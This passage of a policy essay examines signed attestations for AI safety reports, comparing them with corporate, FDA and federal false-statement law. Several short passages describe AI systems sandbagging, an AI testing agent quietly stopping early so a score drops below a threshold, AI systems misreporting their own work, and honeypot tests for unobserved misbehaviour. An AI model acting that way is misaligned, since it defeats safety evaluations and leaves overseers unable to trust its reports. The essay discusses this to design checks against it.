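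"Run" needs a definition, because otherwise a developer could leave unwelcome results off the list by calling them experiments. A sensible definition would count every time staff gave the model the test problems and obtained a score. The developer could still keep results off the list by changing the test slightly and renaming it, so the claim ends with a general statement about omissions.

A team that changed the marking rules after seeing the answers could not truthfully make the claim about methods. The claim would also require developers to publish details that readers need to interpret a score. Dhar and colleagues tried to fill in a standard reporting card for OLMo-2-1124-7B-Instruct, an openly available model from the Allen Institute for AI. They found a safety score of 80.6 but no metric for it, so a reader could not tell what the score measured. The model's mathematics scores came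 from prompts with four or eight worked examples, while one of its knowledge scores came from a prompt with none.

Departures from the plan need not be misconduct. For clinical data from American trials, eCFR's *Information required in a premarket notification submission* lets a device company state either that each trial followed the rules on protecting patients or why it did not. Claim 3 works the same way. An engineer who finds a faulty marking script halfway through testing should fix it and explain the change, and the signatory can then sign without claiming that the testing followed the plan throughout.

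Claim 4 covers reports that mislead even though every figure is right. A developer that allowed its model one attempt per problem would have to add that a real attacker can try many times. The claim would also cover the marking fault that the engineer found and reported to her manager, but only if the signatory heard about it. A signatory who never asks can truthfully claim not to know, so Annex D has to show what the signatory asked the people who ran the tests. No wording would cover a weakness that nobody has noticed, such as a model deliberately underperforming without leaving any sign of it.

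Claim 5 stops a company from presenting a judgment, such as "the model gives a novice no meaningful help", as a test result. The signatory still vouches that the report does not hide material evidence against the judgment, so labeling it as a judgment does not make it immune from liability. Whether a mistaken opinion should itself lead to liability depends on how serious the error is.

The promise to correct is based on the update clause in Form 356h and on Part 58, under which the study director corrects a final report through a signed amendment that identifies the change and gives the reason. The 15-day period matches SB 53's normal deadline for reporting critical safety incidents. According to Delaney and colleagues, that deadline is 24 hours when danger is imminent. A correction may also need the shorter deadline if people are relying on the statement for protection.

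### Would signatories say less?

The obvious objection is that lawyers would turn "The model solved 10 of 100 problems" into "the model showed limited performance in some settings", which is almost impossible to disprove and gives the reader almost no information. One commenter already saw an incentive to stay quiet in SB 53, and a personal penalty would strengthen it.

Research on company accounts supports the objection. Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk (2009), in *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior*, studied companies involved in 827 class actions over what they had told investors. The companies provided less information after the lawsuits than before. Thomas Bourveau, Yun Lou and Rencheng Wang (2018), in *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure*, found that when American states made one type of shareholder lawsuit harder to bring, affected companies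 issued more earnings forecasts and wrote longer management discussions in their annual reports. Neither paper tested a signed certification, but both suggest that the threat of being sued makes companies disclose less.

Much of the information that companies cut was voluntary, such as forecasts, and a law can make the important parts of a safety report compulsory. But the management discussion is already compulsory for American companies, and its length still changed with the legal risk. Companies have a lot of freedom over what goes into it, and a rule that only told AI developers to "summarise testing" would leave them the same freedom. The rule should require the number of problems, the attempts allowed per problem, the score for every run and the margin of error, because lawyers cannot easily hedge specific numbers.

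Delaney and colleagues offer a starting list of contents for reports on internal models: scores on tests of advanced capabilities, logs of observed misbehaviour, the permissions that a model has inside the company, and the results of "honeypot" tests, which give a model an apparent chance to misbehave unobserved. They would put information about defences against malicious employees in a confidential annex for regulators, since publishing it could help those employees. The annex also removes an excuse for vagueness, because the company can give the regulator precise facts without publishing them.

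A company must also face a consequence for leaving out required information. If a device notification lacks information that the FDA needs, the agency can ask for it, and under the regulation in eCFR the FDA treats the notification as withdrawn if the company does not answer within 30 days. The company then cannot sell the device based on that notification. A Californian AI developer does not need the state's approval to release a model, so an evasive report does not delay its product. An AI rule without an approval stage would have to make a blank or meaningless entry itself a violation.

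A more worrying version of the objection is that companies would test less, and compulsory entries do not fully answer it. If every bad score has to appear in Annex B, a company can most safely avoid one by not running the test. The rule would therefore need to set a minimum programme of tests, and even then a developer might drop the exploratory work that finds unexpected dangers. Letting staff report exploratory runs briefly, unless a result is material, would reduce this risk.

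Hedging is easier to handle once the statement separates facts from judgments. The team knows how many problems the model solved, so hedging that number is evasive, but hedging a judgment can be honest. "We think the model gives novices little help, but we tested only written questions and our experts disagreed" is more useful than a confident sentence, and a signatory should not be punished merely because the experts who disagreed turned out to be right. Drafters should not put "to the best of my knowledge" in front of every claim. In the model attestation, the phrase covers claims 1 to 3, which depend on other people's work, and it comes with a duty to inquire.

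The duty to correct also makes it less risky to speak plainly. Signatories will prefer vague statements if any error can ruin them, so the law should not treat a prompt correction by itself as evidence that the signatory lied. It should treat a company that hides a known error much more harshly. However, a company could avoid corrections by never rechecking its work. Dhar and colleagues propose a public procedure for challenging a developer's claims, with a named team to answer challenges and published timelines for its decisions. Outsiders could then start a review that the company would rather avoid.

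Some opposition to signatures is about paperwork rather than candour. In *Whether Form FDA 3674 should accompany all clinical submissions*, BIO, a trade association then representing more than 1,200 biotechnology companies and other organisations, accepted the FDA's aim of improving public access to trial information. Its comments dealt with whether the certification form had to accompany every clinical submission about an experimental drug. AI developers could fairly make the same complaint if they had to attach an attestation to every draft and routine update. One attestation for each final report, with a short signed amendment for each correction, would preserve most of the benefit.

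### Where the comparison with drug trials breaks down

A drug trial usually has a protocol that specifies which patients can enroll, the dose, the length of treatment and the main endpoint, which is the outcome used to determine whether the drug worked. For a cancer drug, the endpoint might be how long patients live. Companies often discuss the design with the FDA beforehand, and doctors broadly agree that survival matters. An investigator who promises to follow the protocol is therefore committing to a plan that outsiders can judge.

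AI developers have no equivalent for most dangerous abilities. Experts do not agree on which test shows that a model would help a novice make a biological weapon, or on what score should cause alarm. Under claim 3, a company could faithfully follow a plan it designed to produce a reassuring answer. Requiring the company to file its plan with a regulator before testing would at least prevent it from rewriting the plan afterwards and give officials a chance to object to a weak one.

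AI tests are also far more numerous than drug trials and easier to hide. A large drug trial takes years and involves hospitals, ethics boards and patients, so a company would find it hard to conceal one completely. An engineer can run a hundred problems through an AI model in an afternoon and delete the results. A list of all runs is therefore more necessary for AI than for drugs, but it is longer and harder to verify, and it depends on logs that staff cannot edit secretly.

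A drug's active ingredient stays the same after approval, while an AI developer can quickly change its model's instructions, tools or safeguards. The attestation can describe the set-up that staff tested and any differences between it and the product that are known on the day of signing. Because it can't cover later changes, the rule has to specify which ones require new tests and a new signature.

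Device notifications suggest a partial solution to the lack of accepted endpoints, because they compare a new product with an existing one. An AI developer could test its new model and its previous one on the same problems, with the same tools and number of attempts. A signatory could then certify, for example, that the old model solved 10 problems and the new one solved 30, even if experts still disagreed about what score would be dangerous. Delaney and colleagues similarly want developers' evidence to include comparisons with public models. But a series of small increases can add up to a large one, so each report should also give the score of an older model that stays the same from one release to the next.

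## Choosing who signs and what they must check first

In a large company, no one person knows everything in a long report. American lawmakers faced this problem with company accounts after the collapse of the energy trader Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom, whose chief executives denied knowing about the accounting frauds. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires two senior officers to sign the accounts and makes them responsible for a system for reporting problems to them.

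### How two officers certify a company's accounts

Section 302, as printed in the U.S. Code (2010), covers the annual and quarterly reports that companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator. The chief executive and the chief financial officer each certify that they have reviewed the report and that, based on their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and fairly presents the company's finances.

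The clause on omissions is narrower than the FDA's wording for devices. Officers certify only that the report leaves out no material fact whose absence would make its own statements misleading. A developer that published the 10% biology score without the 65% would violate a rule like this, but one that left biology out of the report might not.

The rest of the certificate concerns internal controls, the procedures by which a company records and checks its figures. The officers certify that they are responsible for the controls, that they designed the controls to bring them material information, and that they have recently evaluated whether the controls work. An officer who later says "nobody told me" is therefore admitting that a system they vouched for has failed. The officers must also tell the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in the controls and about any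 fraud, however small, by managers or by staff with a significant role in the controls.

Section 303 makes it illegal for officers and directors to fraudulently mislead the auditor. Section 307 required the SEC to write a rule for lawyers who find evidence of a serious violation. They must report it to the company's chief lawyer or chief executive, and then to the board if they get no proper response. A similar duty would be useful for AI developers' lawyers, because they edit safety reports late in the process.

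Section 906, which the U.S. Congress placed in the part of the Act on penalties for white-collar crime, requires the same two officers to sign a second, shorter certificate. It states that the report fully complies with the securities law and fairly presents the company's finances. The required wording has no "based on my knowledge" limit, although many officers add one. The penalties apply only to an officer who certifies a report knowing that it falls short. The maximum is a $1 million fine and ten years in prison, or $5 million and twenty years if the officer does so wilfully.

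The two Sarbanes-Oxley certificates let the authorities treat different failures differently. The SEC can bring a civil case over a section 302 certificate, while prosecutors must prove knowledge to use section 906. An AI law could do the same by requiring a detailed statement to the regulator about the tests and a short certificate that carries criminal penalties for deliberate lies.

### What companies built underneath

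According to *Securities and Exchange Commission*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office, the SEC's rule requires companies to maintain and regularly evaluate "disclosure controls and procedures". These cover all the information that companies' reports must contain, not only the accounts. When the SEC issued the rule in 2002, it also recommended that companies set up a disclosure committee of senior staff to decide what is important enough to report. It suggested including the chief accountant, the top lawyer and the head of risk management.

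Companies added the sub-certifications themselves, since neither the Act nor the SEC required them. At the end of a quarter, the finance manager of each division closes the books and signs a form. The manager typically states that the division's figures are complete and that they know of no unrecorded contracts or suspected fraud, and lists any exceptions. For example, a German subsidiary's finance manager might write that a customer is disputing a €4 million invoice.

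The disclosure committee reads the exceptions alongside the draft report. It might decide that the German dispute is too small to mention, or that three similar disputes together point to a problem with a product. The chief executive and finance chief then question the committee, and usually the auditors, before they sign.

The exceptions are the most valuable part of this procedure. If every manager returns a clean form every quarter, the officers learn very little. In the AI example, the engineer who found the faulty marking script told her manager, but a drafter still copied the old score. A form with a space for known faults would have given the people who approve the report a second way to learn of the problem, if someone had compared the forms with the draft.

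### Three other designs

New York's cybersecurity rule for financial companies, 23 NYCRR 500.17, gives signatories a choice that Sarbanes-Oxley does not. By 15 April each year, a bank or insurer must file either a certification that it materially complied with the rule during the previous year or an acknowledgment that it did not. In an acknowledgment, the company has to identify the sections it broke, describe how far it fell short, and either give a timetable for fixing the problem or confirm that it has been fixed. The highest-ranking executive and the chief information security officer both sign, and the company keeps the supporting records for five years.

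The second option makes honesty easier. If a form offers only one statement and that statement is false, the signatory has to sign it anyway or refuse to file, and refusing looks bad. An AI developer that skipped two of the tests in its framework could use a New York-style form to admit this and promise the results by a certain date.

Admitting a violation does not excuse it, though, and under SB 53 a large developer that made the same admission could face a penalty of up to $1 million. For the option of acknowledging a violation to work, the authority has to penalise a false certificate much more severely than an honest acknowledgment. New York's regulator has acted on false certificates. In 2021 the brokerage National Securities Corporation agreed to a $3 million penalty, imposed on the company itself, in a case that included a false certification of compliance for 2019.

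California's privacy agency bases its choice of signatory on responsibilities rather than title. Since January 2026, its regulations have required businesses to assess the risks of certain uses of personal data, such as selling it. A member of the executive team must submit information about those assessments to the agency. That person must be directly responsible for the company's compliance with the risk-assessment rules and know enough about the assessments to provide accurate information. The executive attests that the business carried out the assessments and declares, under penalty of perjury, that the submitted information is true and correct. The first submissions are due in April 2028.

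California had dropped perjury from SB 1047's certification only the year before the agency finalised this rule. But the privacy attestation covers facts that are much easier to confirm, such as how many assessments the business conducted and which types of personal data they involved. The agency has to request the full reports separately, so an executive can confirm the submission without vouching for anyone's judgment about risk.

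Auditors use a private version of the same idea. Before an auditor signs an opinion on a company's accounts, senior managers must give the auditor a signed representation letter. In it, they confirm that they have handed over all the financial records and minutes, and they disclose any fraud they know about. Under the American standard for audits of listed companies, the auditor cannot give a clean opinion if management refuses to provide the letter. The auditor must still do their own checks, but the letter prevents managers from later claiming that they weren't asked about these matters.

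An outside evaluator can test the AI model it receives, but it cannot see whether the company gave it the right version or withheld an alarming result, so it needs written confirmation from the company. A short letter could confirm that the version was right and that no such result was withheld, and list every internal test on the same subject. The letter would also help show later whether the evaluator or the company was at fault.

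### The FRONTIER Act's outside signatories

The federal bill instead relies on outsiders' signatures. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it followed its own framework. As in Illinois, the lead auditor would sign to certify the results. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republicans and three Democrats as the bill's sponsors.

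Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would also need a licensed independent verification organisation. The organisation would report at least every six months on whether the developer's safeguards are adequate. Its lead partner would certify that the report is accurate and omits no material information, that the organisation was qualified and free of conflicts of interest, and that the assessment followed the regulations. The bill does not require a developer's executive to sign any reports connected with these audits and assessments.

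The partner's certificate is stricter than the one for company accounts, because it has no "based on my knowledge" limit. However, a duty to describe any material limits on what the organisation could see gives the partner some protection. The organisation would also send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first.

But victims would find it very hard to sue over a careless assessment. A licensed organisation would be immune from claims for losses that arise when a model it assessed causes a catastrophe. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct. The victim would have to prove that misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. An organisation that had met its obligations and followed the government's rules could not be found to have committed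 wilful misconduct.

The main argument for immunity is that a single catastrophe could cause far more damage than any verification firm could pay for, and few firms would accept the work if one missed warning might bankrupt them. The bill also leaves the government some ways to punish bad work. The government would have to revoke an organisation's licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the organisation had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix. The bill sets no fine for organisations that break its ban on knowing misrepresentations, but the report goes to a federal official, so a deliberate lie could still be a crime under the general false-statement law. The immunity clause protects the organisation but does not mention the partner who signs, so a court might have to decide whether the partner is also immune.

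King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the bill for using licensed organisations instead of fixing technical standards in law. That is a good reason to have outside experts judge a developer's safeguards, but a weaker reason to leave out the developer's executives, who control what those experts see. The bill would fine a company for a material misrepresentation in its response to an assessment, but would not require anyone at the company to sign that response.

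Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that her version still relies on independent verification organisations, but that Jay Obernolte, who co-led the original, has not formally joined it. They also report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Outside auditors may therefore be at work well before any American law specifies who inside a company must sign.

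### Who could sign at an AI developer

The chief executive has the most power. If a test needs another three weeks, the chief executive can postpone the launch and find the staff to finish it. A chief executive who has to sign may also be less inclined to treat testing as an obstacle. But few chief executives can tell whether a biology score is sound, and they often stand to gain or lose a lot of money and reputation from the release.

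Distance from the work can also make a chief executive harder to convict. At the hospital company HealthSouth, the former finance chief Weston Smith pleaded guilty in 2003 to charges that included certifying false accounts. A jury acquitted the chief executive, Richard Scrushy, in 2005 after his lawyers argued that subordinates had hidden the fraud from him.

The head of safety usually understands the evidence much better than the chief executive does, and can question the test teams without having someone explain the technical details. But the chief executive can overrule or dismiss the head of safety, so a head of safety who signs alone could be personally answerable for a launch date they argued against. Many developers would also have to create the job first, because few of their frameworks describe a dedicated risk executive.

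The evaluation lead is the natural choice to certify facts about the tests, because they know which runs failed and which prompts raised the score. But they have the least power to delay a release, and normally lose control of the text once lawyers and communications staff start editing. They can fairly certify the results, but not a published summary that other people wrote.

An outside evaluator is the most independent of the four, but usually not fully independent, because the developer often pays for the work and controls access. Evaluators generally have no power over a release, though the FRONTIER Act would give verification organisations some. If one found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model's use.

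Who should sign depends partly on why safety reports go wrong. If the usual cause is commercial pressure from the top, the law should require the chief executive to sign, because nobody below can resist that pressure for long. If most errors come from information getting lost on its way up the company, the head of safety or the evaluation lead will catch more of them as the signatory. There is too little public evidence about AI safety reports to say which cause is more common.

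New York's two signatures are a reasonable compromise because they pair authority with expertise. However, each signatory may assume that the other has checked, and can say so after a failure. Having them sign different statements would reduce this problem. The head of safety could certify the evidence, and the chief executive could certify that the head of safety had the staff, access and authority to gather it.

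### A chain of signatures for one release

Suppose the developer in the biology example plans to release its model on 30 June. On 2 June, staff run the hundred problems, and the marking script gives a score of 10, well below the 25% threshold for stronger safeguards. The chain below uses the model attestation, whose annexes record the test set-up (A), every run (B), the written plan (C) and the signatory's inquiries (D).

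| Signatory | What they sign for | What they should see first |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer who ran the test | The set-up and the full list of runs | Automatic computer logs; the marking script and its history of changes; all reported faults |
| Biology lead | The plan, departures from it, and the judgments drawn from the scores | The test problems; a sample of raw answers, marked by hand; scores from other set-ups |
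| Release manager | The tested model is the one going out, apart from listed differences | Identifiers of both versions; changes made after testing; reports of misbehaviour during internal use |
| Head of safety | The whole attestation | All three sub-certifications, unedited; the outside evaluator's findings; every later edit to the report |
| Chief executive | The head of safety had the resources to investigate and the authority to delay the release | The final report; a list of unresolved objections; a private conversation with the head of safety |

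On 10 June the engineer notices that the script has been rejecting correct answers written as lists. Her form has a question about known faults, "whether or not you have fixed them", so she describes it there. The biology lead can no longer sign for the score. The team marks the same hundred answers again and gets a score of 27, which is above the threshold.

The head of safety must now make sure the report contains the new score and the company adds the stronger safeguards before release. If the safeguards need another month, the chief executive has to choose between moving the release date and signing a statement that the head of safety will not support. Both scores, 10 and 27, stay in Annex B with the reason for the change.

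This chain can miss things that happen after the forms come in. For example, the engineer might sign on 12 June and find another fault on 20 June. Each person should therefore confirm their form the day before the final signature, which takes a few minutes if nothing has changed. The head of safety should also compare the final text with the version the biology lead approved, because an editor may have removed a caveat after that approval.

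The release manager's form covers reports from internal use because formal tests can miss problems that appear in daily work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's pre-deployment evaluations missed and that appeared during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and improved its monitoring before restoring limited access. An evaluation lead who had looked only at the original tests could have signed honestly without knowing about these failures.

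Any outside evaluator should sign its own report and confirm that the developer has described the report's findings fairly. It should not sign for tests it did not see. The chief executive's papers should include the developer's representation letter to the evaluator, so that the chief executive knows what the developer has promised.

### Does the chain push blame downward?

Critics of sub-certification fairly object that a chief executive who collects twenty signed forms can say after a failure that twenty people misled the company. Those people may have had two days to sign, no power over the deadline, and a manager who made it clear that exceptions were unwelcome. They are also less likely than the chief executive to be able to afford a good lawyer.

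The usual reply is that a sub-certification makes more people responsible without reducing anyone else's responsibility. Under section 302, the two officers are responsible for the controls no matter how many people sign below them. A good form can also protect a junior employee. If the engineer wrote on the form on 10 June that the script was faulty, the company cannot easily claim on 10 August that she kept it to herself, and her managers cannot easily claim they did not know.

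The reply holds only if the forms record bad news. A form with only a signature line does mainly protect the executives. An AI law that relies on sub-certifications should therefore limit each one to facts the signer knows first-hand and require space on the form for doubts. Employees should be able to refuse to sign and to send their reasons to the head of safety without going through their own manager. The law should not punish junior staff for honest mistakes on these forms, but anyone who invents a result should still be liable.

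Employees also need protection from retaliation. Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who provide evidence of fraud. Without similar protection, an engineer who reports a fault two weeks before a launch takes a personal risk for the benefit of a much better-paid signatory.

Even with better forms, a senior signatory has to rely on other people's work, and the more thorough the chain, the more reasonable that reliance looks. A chief executive with a complete set of clean forms will be hard to hold liable under any rule that requires knowledge, even if the report is badly wrong. Some people will see that as fair to someone who took proper care, and others as a reason to make senior managers liable without proof of knowledge.

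### When AI systems run the tests

Sarbanes-Oxley rests on the assumption that a person at the bottom of the chain did the work. This is less and less true at AI developers, where AI systems now write test problems, operate the model under test and mark its answers. These systems are not legal persons and cannot sign anything, so the lowest signatory is often an engineer who supervised them and read their summary.

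That summary may leave out a lot. In its July 2026 account of long-running models, OpenAI warned that the models' persistence gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions. An agent that spends many hours on a test could take a shortcut at any point, and the engineer might never look at that part of the work.

The AI system that does the testing could be unreliable, whereas earlier worries about sandbagging concerned the model under test. Suppose an agent has to find the prompts and tools that bring out a model's best performance on the biology problems. If it stopped early without reporting it and the score fell by a third, a true 30% would come out as 20%, below the threshold. The engineer could supervise the agent in good faith and still receive poor work that looks like an honest attempt.

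Marking is the easier part to check. If an AI system marks a thousand answers and gets 5% of them wrong, an expert who re-marks a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If only 2% are wrong, the chance falls to about 70%. A developer can choose the sample size based on how close the score is to the threshold, and the biology lead can see the result before signing.

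Re-marking answers will not show whether an agent made a weak attempt to set up the test. To check for that, a developer could give the agent the same set-up job twice, described once as safety testing and once as ordinary product work, and see whether it does worse on the first. The developer could also have a different company's model repeat the job, or ask an experienced engineer to try to beat the agent's score over a few days. These checks take time and money, and two models may share the same fault, so agreement between them is only moderate evidence that both did their best.

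The sub-certifications should show which work people did and which work AI systems did. The engineer's form would name each AI system that ran or marked part of the test, describe what a person checked, and give the results of those checks. The head of safety would learn much more from "An AI agent chose the prompts, and one engineer spent three days trying to improve on them without success" than from "staff elicited the model's full capabilities".

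Section 302's rule on fraud would also adapt well. It covers even trivial fraud, because someone who cheats on small things may be unreliable on large ones. An AI developer's signatories could likewise have to disclose every known case in which an AI system they relied on for testing misreported its own work, whether or not the misreporting changed a score. Outside evaluators would then know which tests to rerun independently.

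## Deciding what the signatory must have known

An executive who signs a false safety report may have invented the figures, ignored a warning, or trusted a colleague who made an honest mistake. Whether the executive is liable depends on the knowledge standard, which is what a person must have known, suspected or neglected to be liable for a false statement. Signatories are safest asking no questions if the law punishes only deliberate lies, but competent people may refuse to sign if it punishes every careless error.

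### From deliberate lies to carelessness

Suppose a report says that the model solved 12% of the biology problems, below the 25% threshold. The true figure is 31%.

A signatory makes a knowing false statement if she certifies a score of 12% when she knows it is 31%. The statement is wilful if she also knows that certifying a false score is against the law. A founder who thinks the law covers only released models, and certifies a score she knows is false for an internal one, has acted knowingly but perhaps not wilfully.

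Courts treat a person who is wilfully blind to a fact as if they knew it. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court set two conditions for wilful blindness. The person must believe there is a high probability that the fact exists, and must deliberately avoid learning of it. For example, the biology lead writes, "We need to talk about the June runs before you sign," and the chief executive, guessing that the news is bad, puts off the meeting until after the launch.

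Politicians use the term "willful blindness" more loosely than courts do. Hashim and colleagues report that Representative Brian Mast accused Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of "very willful blindness" after Huang denied knowing that Nvidia chips were reaching China through a company called Megaspeed. In court, an accuser would have to prove that Huang suspected the diversion and avoided confirming it, not just that he should have known about it.

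A reckless signatory knows there is a substantial risk that the statement is false and signs anyway. For example, she might know that a model's scores vary widely with the prompt and that the team tried only one prompt, yet certify that the model lacks a dangerous ability.

A negligent signatory never thinks about the risk, although a reasonable person in the same job would. She sees 12% in the draft, assumes it covers every run, and doesn't ask. One email can be enough to distinguish recklessness from negligence. If she wrote to a colleague, "I hope the other prompts don't change this," she was aware of the risk.

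Statutes do not use words like "knowingly" consistently. In the False Claims Act, which punishes people who cheat the federal government out of money, "knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. An AI law should therefore define the word.

### The federal crime of making a false statement

The warning on many FDA forms refers to 18 U.S.C. 1001, which the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress, calls "a kind of perjury not under oath" in *Perjury Under Federal Law* (2014). *18 U.S. Code § 1001* applies to anyone who "knowingly and willfully" does one of three things in a matter within federal jurisdiction:

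- conceals a material fact by a trick, scheme or device;
- makes a materially false statement;
- uses a document, knowing that it contains a materially false statement.

The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or eight if the offence involves terrorism. Prosecutors use the law regularly. TRAC, which compiles federal court records, counted 218 prosecutions and 190 convictions in fiscal year 2026 through March.

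The statement can be spoken or written, and it does not have to be made under oath. In *Brogan v. United States* (1998), the Supreme Court held that even a false "no" to an investigator's question can be a crime.

Concealment is harder to prove, because the person must have had a legal duty to reveal the fact. In *United States v. Safavian* (2008), a federal appeals court overturned the concealment convictions of an official who had asked for ethics advice without giving all the facts, since no clear rule required him to volunteer them. A developer that gives a federal agency its 10% single-attempt score but withholds the 65% could use the same defence unless a law, form or agreement required it to report both.

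The falsehood must also be material, and the words "knowingly and willfully" protect people who make honest mistakes. In 2014 the Justice Department told the Supreme Court that "willfully" in section 1001 requires proof that defendants knew their conduct was unlawful. They do not have to know which statute they are breaking. A warning printed above the signature line makes it much easier to prove that the signatory knew a false statement would be unlawful.

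Refusing to read the document is a poor defence. In *United States v. Puente* (1993), a man had signed a federal housing form that falsely denied a felony conviction, and said he had not read it. The appeals court upheld his conviction, reasoning that people could otherwise escape the law by not reading what they sign. An executive who reads an inaccurate report but never checks the test records has a stronger defence, because the error can't be found from the report alone.

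The last element is federal jurisdiction, which the Supreme Court interpreted broadly in *United States v. Rodgers* (1984), a case about a man who falsely told the FBI that his wife had been kidnapped. A matter falls within an agency's jurisdiction if it is part of the agency's official functions, even if the agency cannot issue a binding decision about it.

In *United States v. Yermian* (1984), the Court also held that the speaker need not know that the matter is federal. It is unclear how this fits with the Justice Department's later position on wilfulness. For example, an engineer who doesn't realize that an outside tester works for the government might lie to the tester without suspecting that the lie is a crime.

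### Statements that are literally true

The film producer Samuel Bronston was asked under oath whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He truthfully replied that his company had had one, but did not mention his own. The Supreme Court overturned his perjury conviction in *Bronston v. United States* (1973), saying that the lawyer should have asked a follow-up question. Many courts apply the same reasoning to section 1001.

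In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), the Court took a similar view of a related offence, making false statements to influence certain financial institutions and agencies. Patrick Thompson had borrowed $219,000 from a bank in three loans, but later mentioned borrowing $110,000, the amount of the first. The Court held that the statute covers false statements but not statements that are misleading and true, and sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether Thompson's words were false.

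Section 1001 is broader because it also bans concealment and "fraudulent" statements, so the case does not settle how courts would treat a misleading safety report. But a prosecutor would have a weak case for charging "The model solved 10% of the problems in single attempts" as a false statement, because it is true. Since nobody asks the signatory follow-up questions, the form must require the missing facts in advance, as the list of runs in Annex B does.

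Ambiguity in the reporting rules is another defence. In *United States v. Whiteside* (2002), an appeals court overturned the convictions of two hospital executives over how they had classified interest payments in reports to Medicare, the federal health insurance programme. The government had to prove that the reports were false under every reasonable reading of the rules, and the executives' reading was reasonable.

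A claim that a model gives novices "no meaningful help" would have the same problem. Even if the model made novices 20% more successful, the executive could say that 20% is not meaningful. A rule that defined the term as, say, an improvement of less than 10 percentage points in a specified trial would remove much of that defence.

### What "under penalty of perjury" adds

Perjury traditionally means lying under oath. Federal law also lets people make many sworn statements without a notary by signing a declaration that the contents are true "under penalty of perjury". The main perjury statute covers people who wilfully state something material that they do not believe to be true.

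Requiring a signature under penalty of perjury would add less to a federal AI report than its reputation suggests. Perjury carries the same five-year maximum prison sentence as a false statement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2018). It can even be harder to prove, because under the main perjury statute prosecutors traditionally need two witnesses, or one witness and supporting evidence, to show that the statement was false, while Section 1001, the false-statement statute, has no such rule.

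The formula may still make signatories more careful. It also brings in the federal crime of subornation, which is getting someone else to commit perjury (Doyle, 2018, *False Statements and Perjury*). A chief executive who persuaded the head of safety to sign a declaration they both knew to be false could be guilty without signing anything.

The wording matters more on a state form, because section 1001 usually does not apply there. California's Penal Code also treats an unqualified statement that a person does not know to be true as equivalent to one the person knows to be false. An executive therefore takes a serious risk if she declares without qualification that no test found a dangerous ability, when she knows that she has no idea whether one did. California courts do not treat an honest mistake as perjury, so she would be safer if she had a real basis for her belief and explained its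 limits.

### Which AI safety reports section 1001 reaches

| Statement | Within section 1001? |
|---|---|
| System card on a company's website | Not merely because it is there |
| The same card sent to a federal agency for a safety review | Yes |
| Engineer's spoken answer to a federal tester | Yes |
| Risk summary sent to California's Office of Emergency Services | Not ordinarily |
| Answer to an authorised investigation by a congressional committee | Yes |
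| Letter to a senator about a bill | Generally no |
| Paper that a company's lawyers submit to a judge in its own court case | No, though perjury law covers sworn declarations |

The entries on Congress and the courts follow limits that *Title 18, §1001* explains. The others depend mainly on whether the statement concerns a federal agency's official work.

Section 1001 can apply to voluntary reports. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes voluntary agreements under which a Commerce Department centre tests major developers' models before release for cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks. A developer that knowingly gave the centre a weaker model and called it the release version could violate section 1001.

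The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. This raises concerns about the centre's independence but probably does not change whether section 1001 applies, because that section covers the whole executive branch.

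Omissions from voluntary reports are harder to judge, because leaving out a fact counts as concealment only if there was a duty to disclose it. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to design a framework under which developers could voluntarily give the government access to certain models for 30 days before deployment, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. Outsiders therefore could not tell which facts a participating developer had to disclose.

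Promises also need to be treated separately from statements of fact. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the 31 December deadline for hiring outside auditors comes from voluntary pledges by six companies to a White House task force. A company that missed the deadline would not have made a false statement, unless it never meant to keep its promise. Telling the task force in January that it had hired an auditor when it had not would be a false statement of fact. The company could still argue that a voluntary pledge is too peripheral to the government's official functions, though *Rodgers* makes this argument difficult.

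State filings can become federal matters too. Courts have applied section 1001 to false statements made to state agencies that run federally funded programmes, because a federal agency oversees the money. California's AI law, SB 53, does not set up such a programme. But the California Legislature's analysis of the law notes that state officials may pass on reports of critical safety incidents. If a federal agency received a false report this way and relied on it, prosecutors could argue that section 1001 applied. The developer could reply that it had reported only to the state.

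California has its own law making it a felony to knowingly file a false "instrument" in a public office. A state appeals court applied it to false fishing records in *People v. Powers* (2004), but it is unsettled whether a confidential AI risk summary counts as an instrument.

Proposed federal laws would bring many more safety claims within section 1001. The July 2026 U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act would require a developer that redacts its public transparency report to send the full version to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. An engineer who knowingly gave an evaluator a false answer, even in casual conversation, could then be committing a federal crime, so companies would need to train far more people than the official signatory.

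### What California's good-faith exception requires

SB 53's ban on false statements does not include the word "knowingly," so its knowledge standard comes from the good-faith exception. That exception also requires the statement to have been reasonable, which makes the standard similar to negligence.

A company can also lose the exception by making a reasonable-looking statement in bad faith. Suppose a respected outside expert concludes that the model is safe, and the company's leaders quote that conclusion in the report even though they believe the expert missed a serious problem. Relying on an expert would usually be reasonable, but the leaders acted in bad faith because they did not believe what they published.

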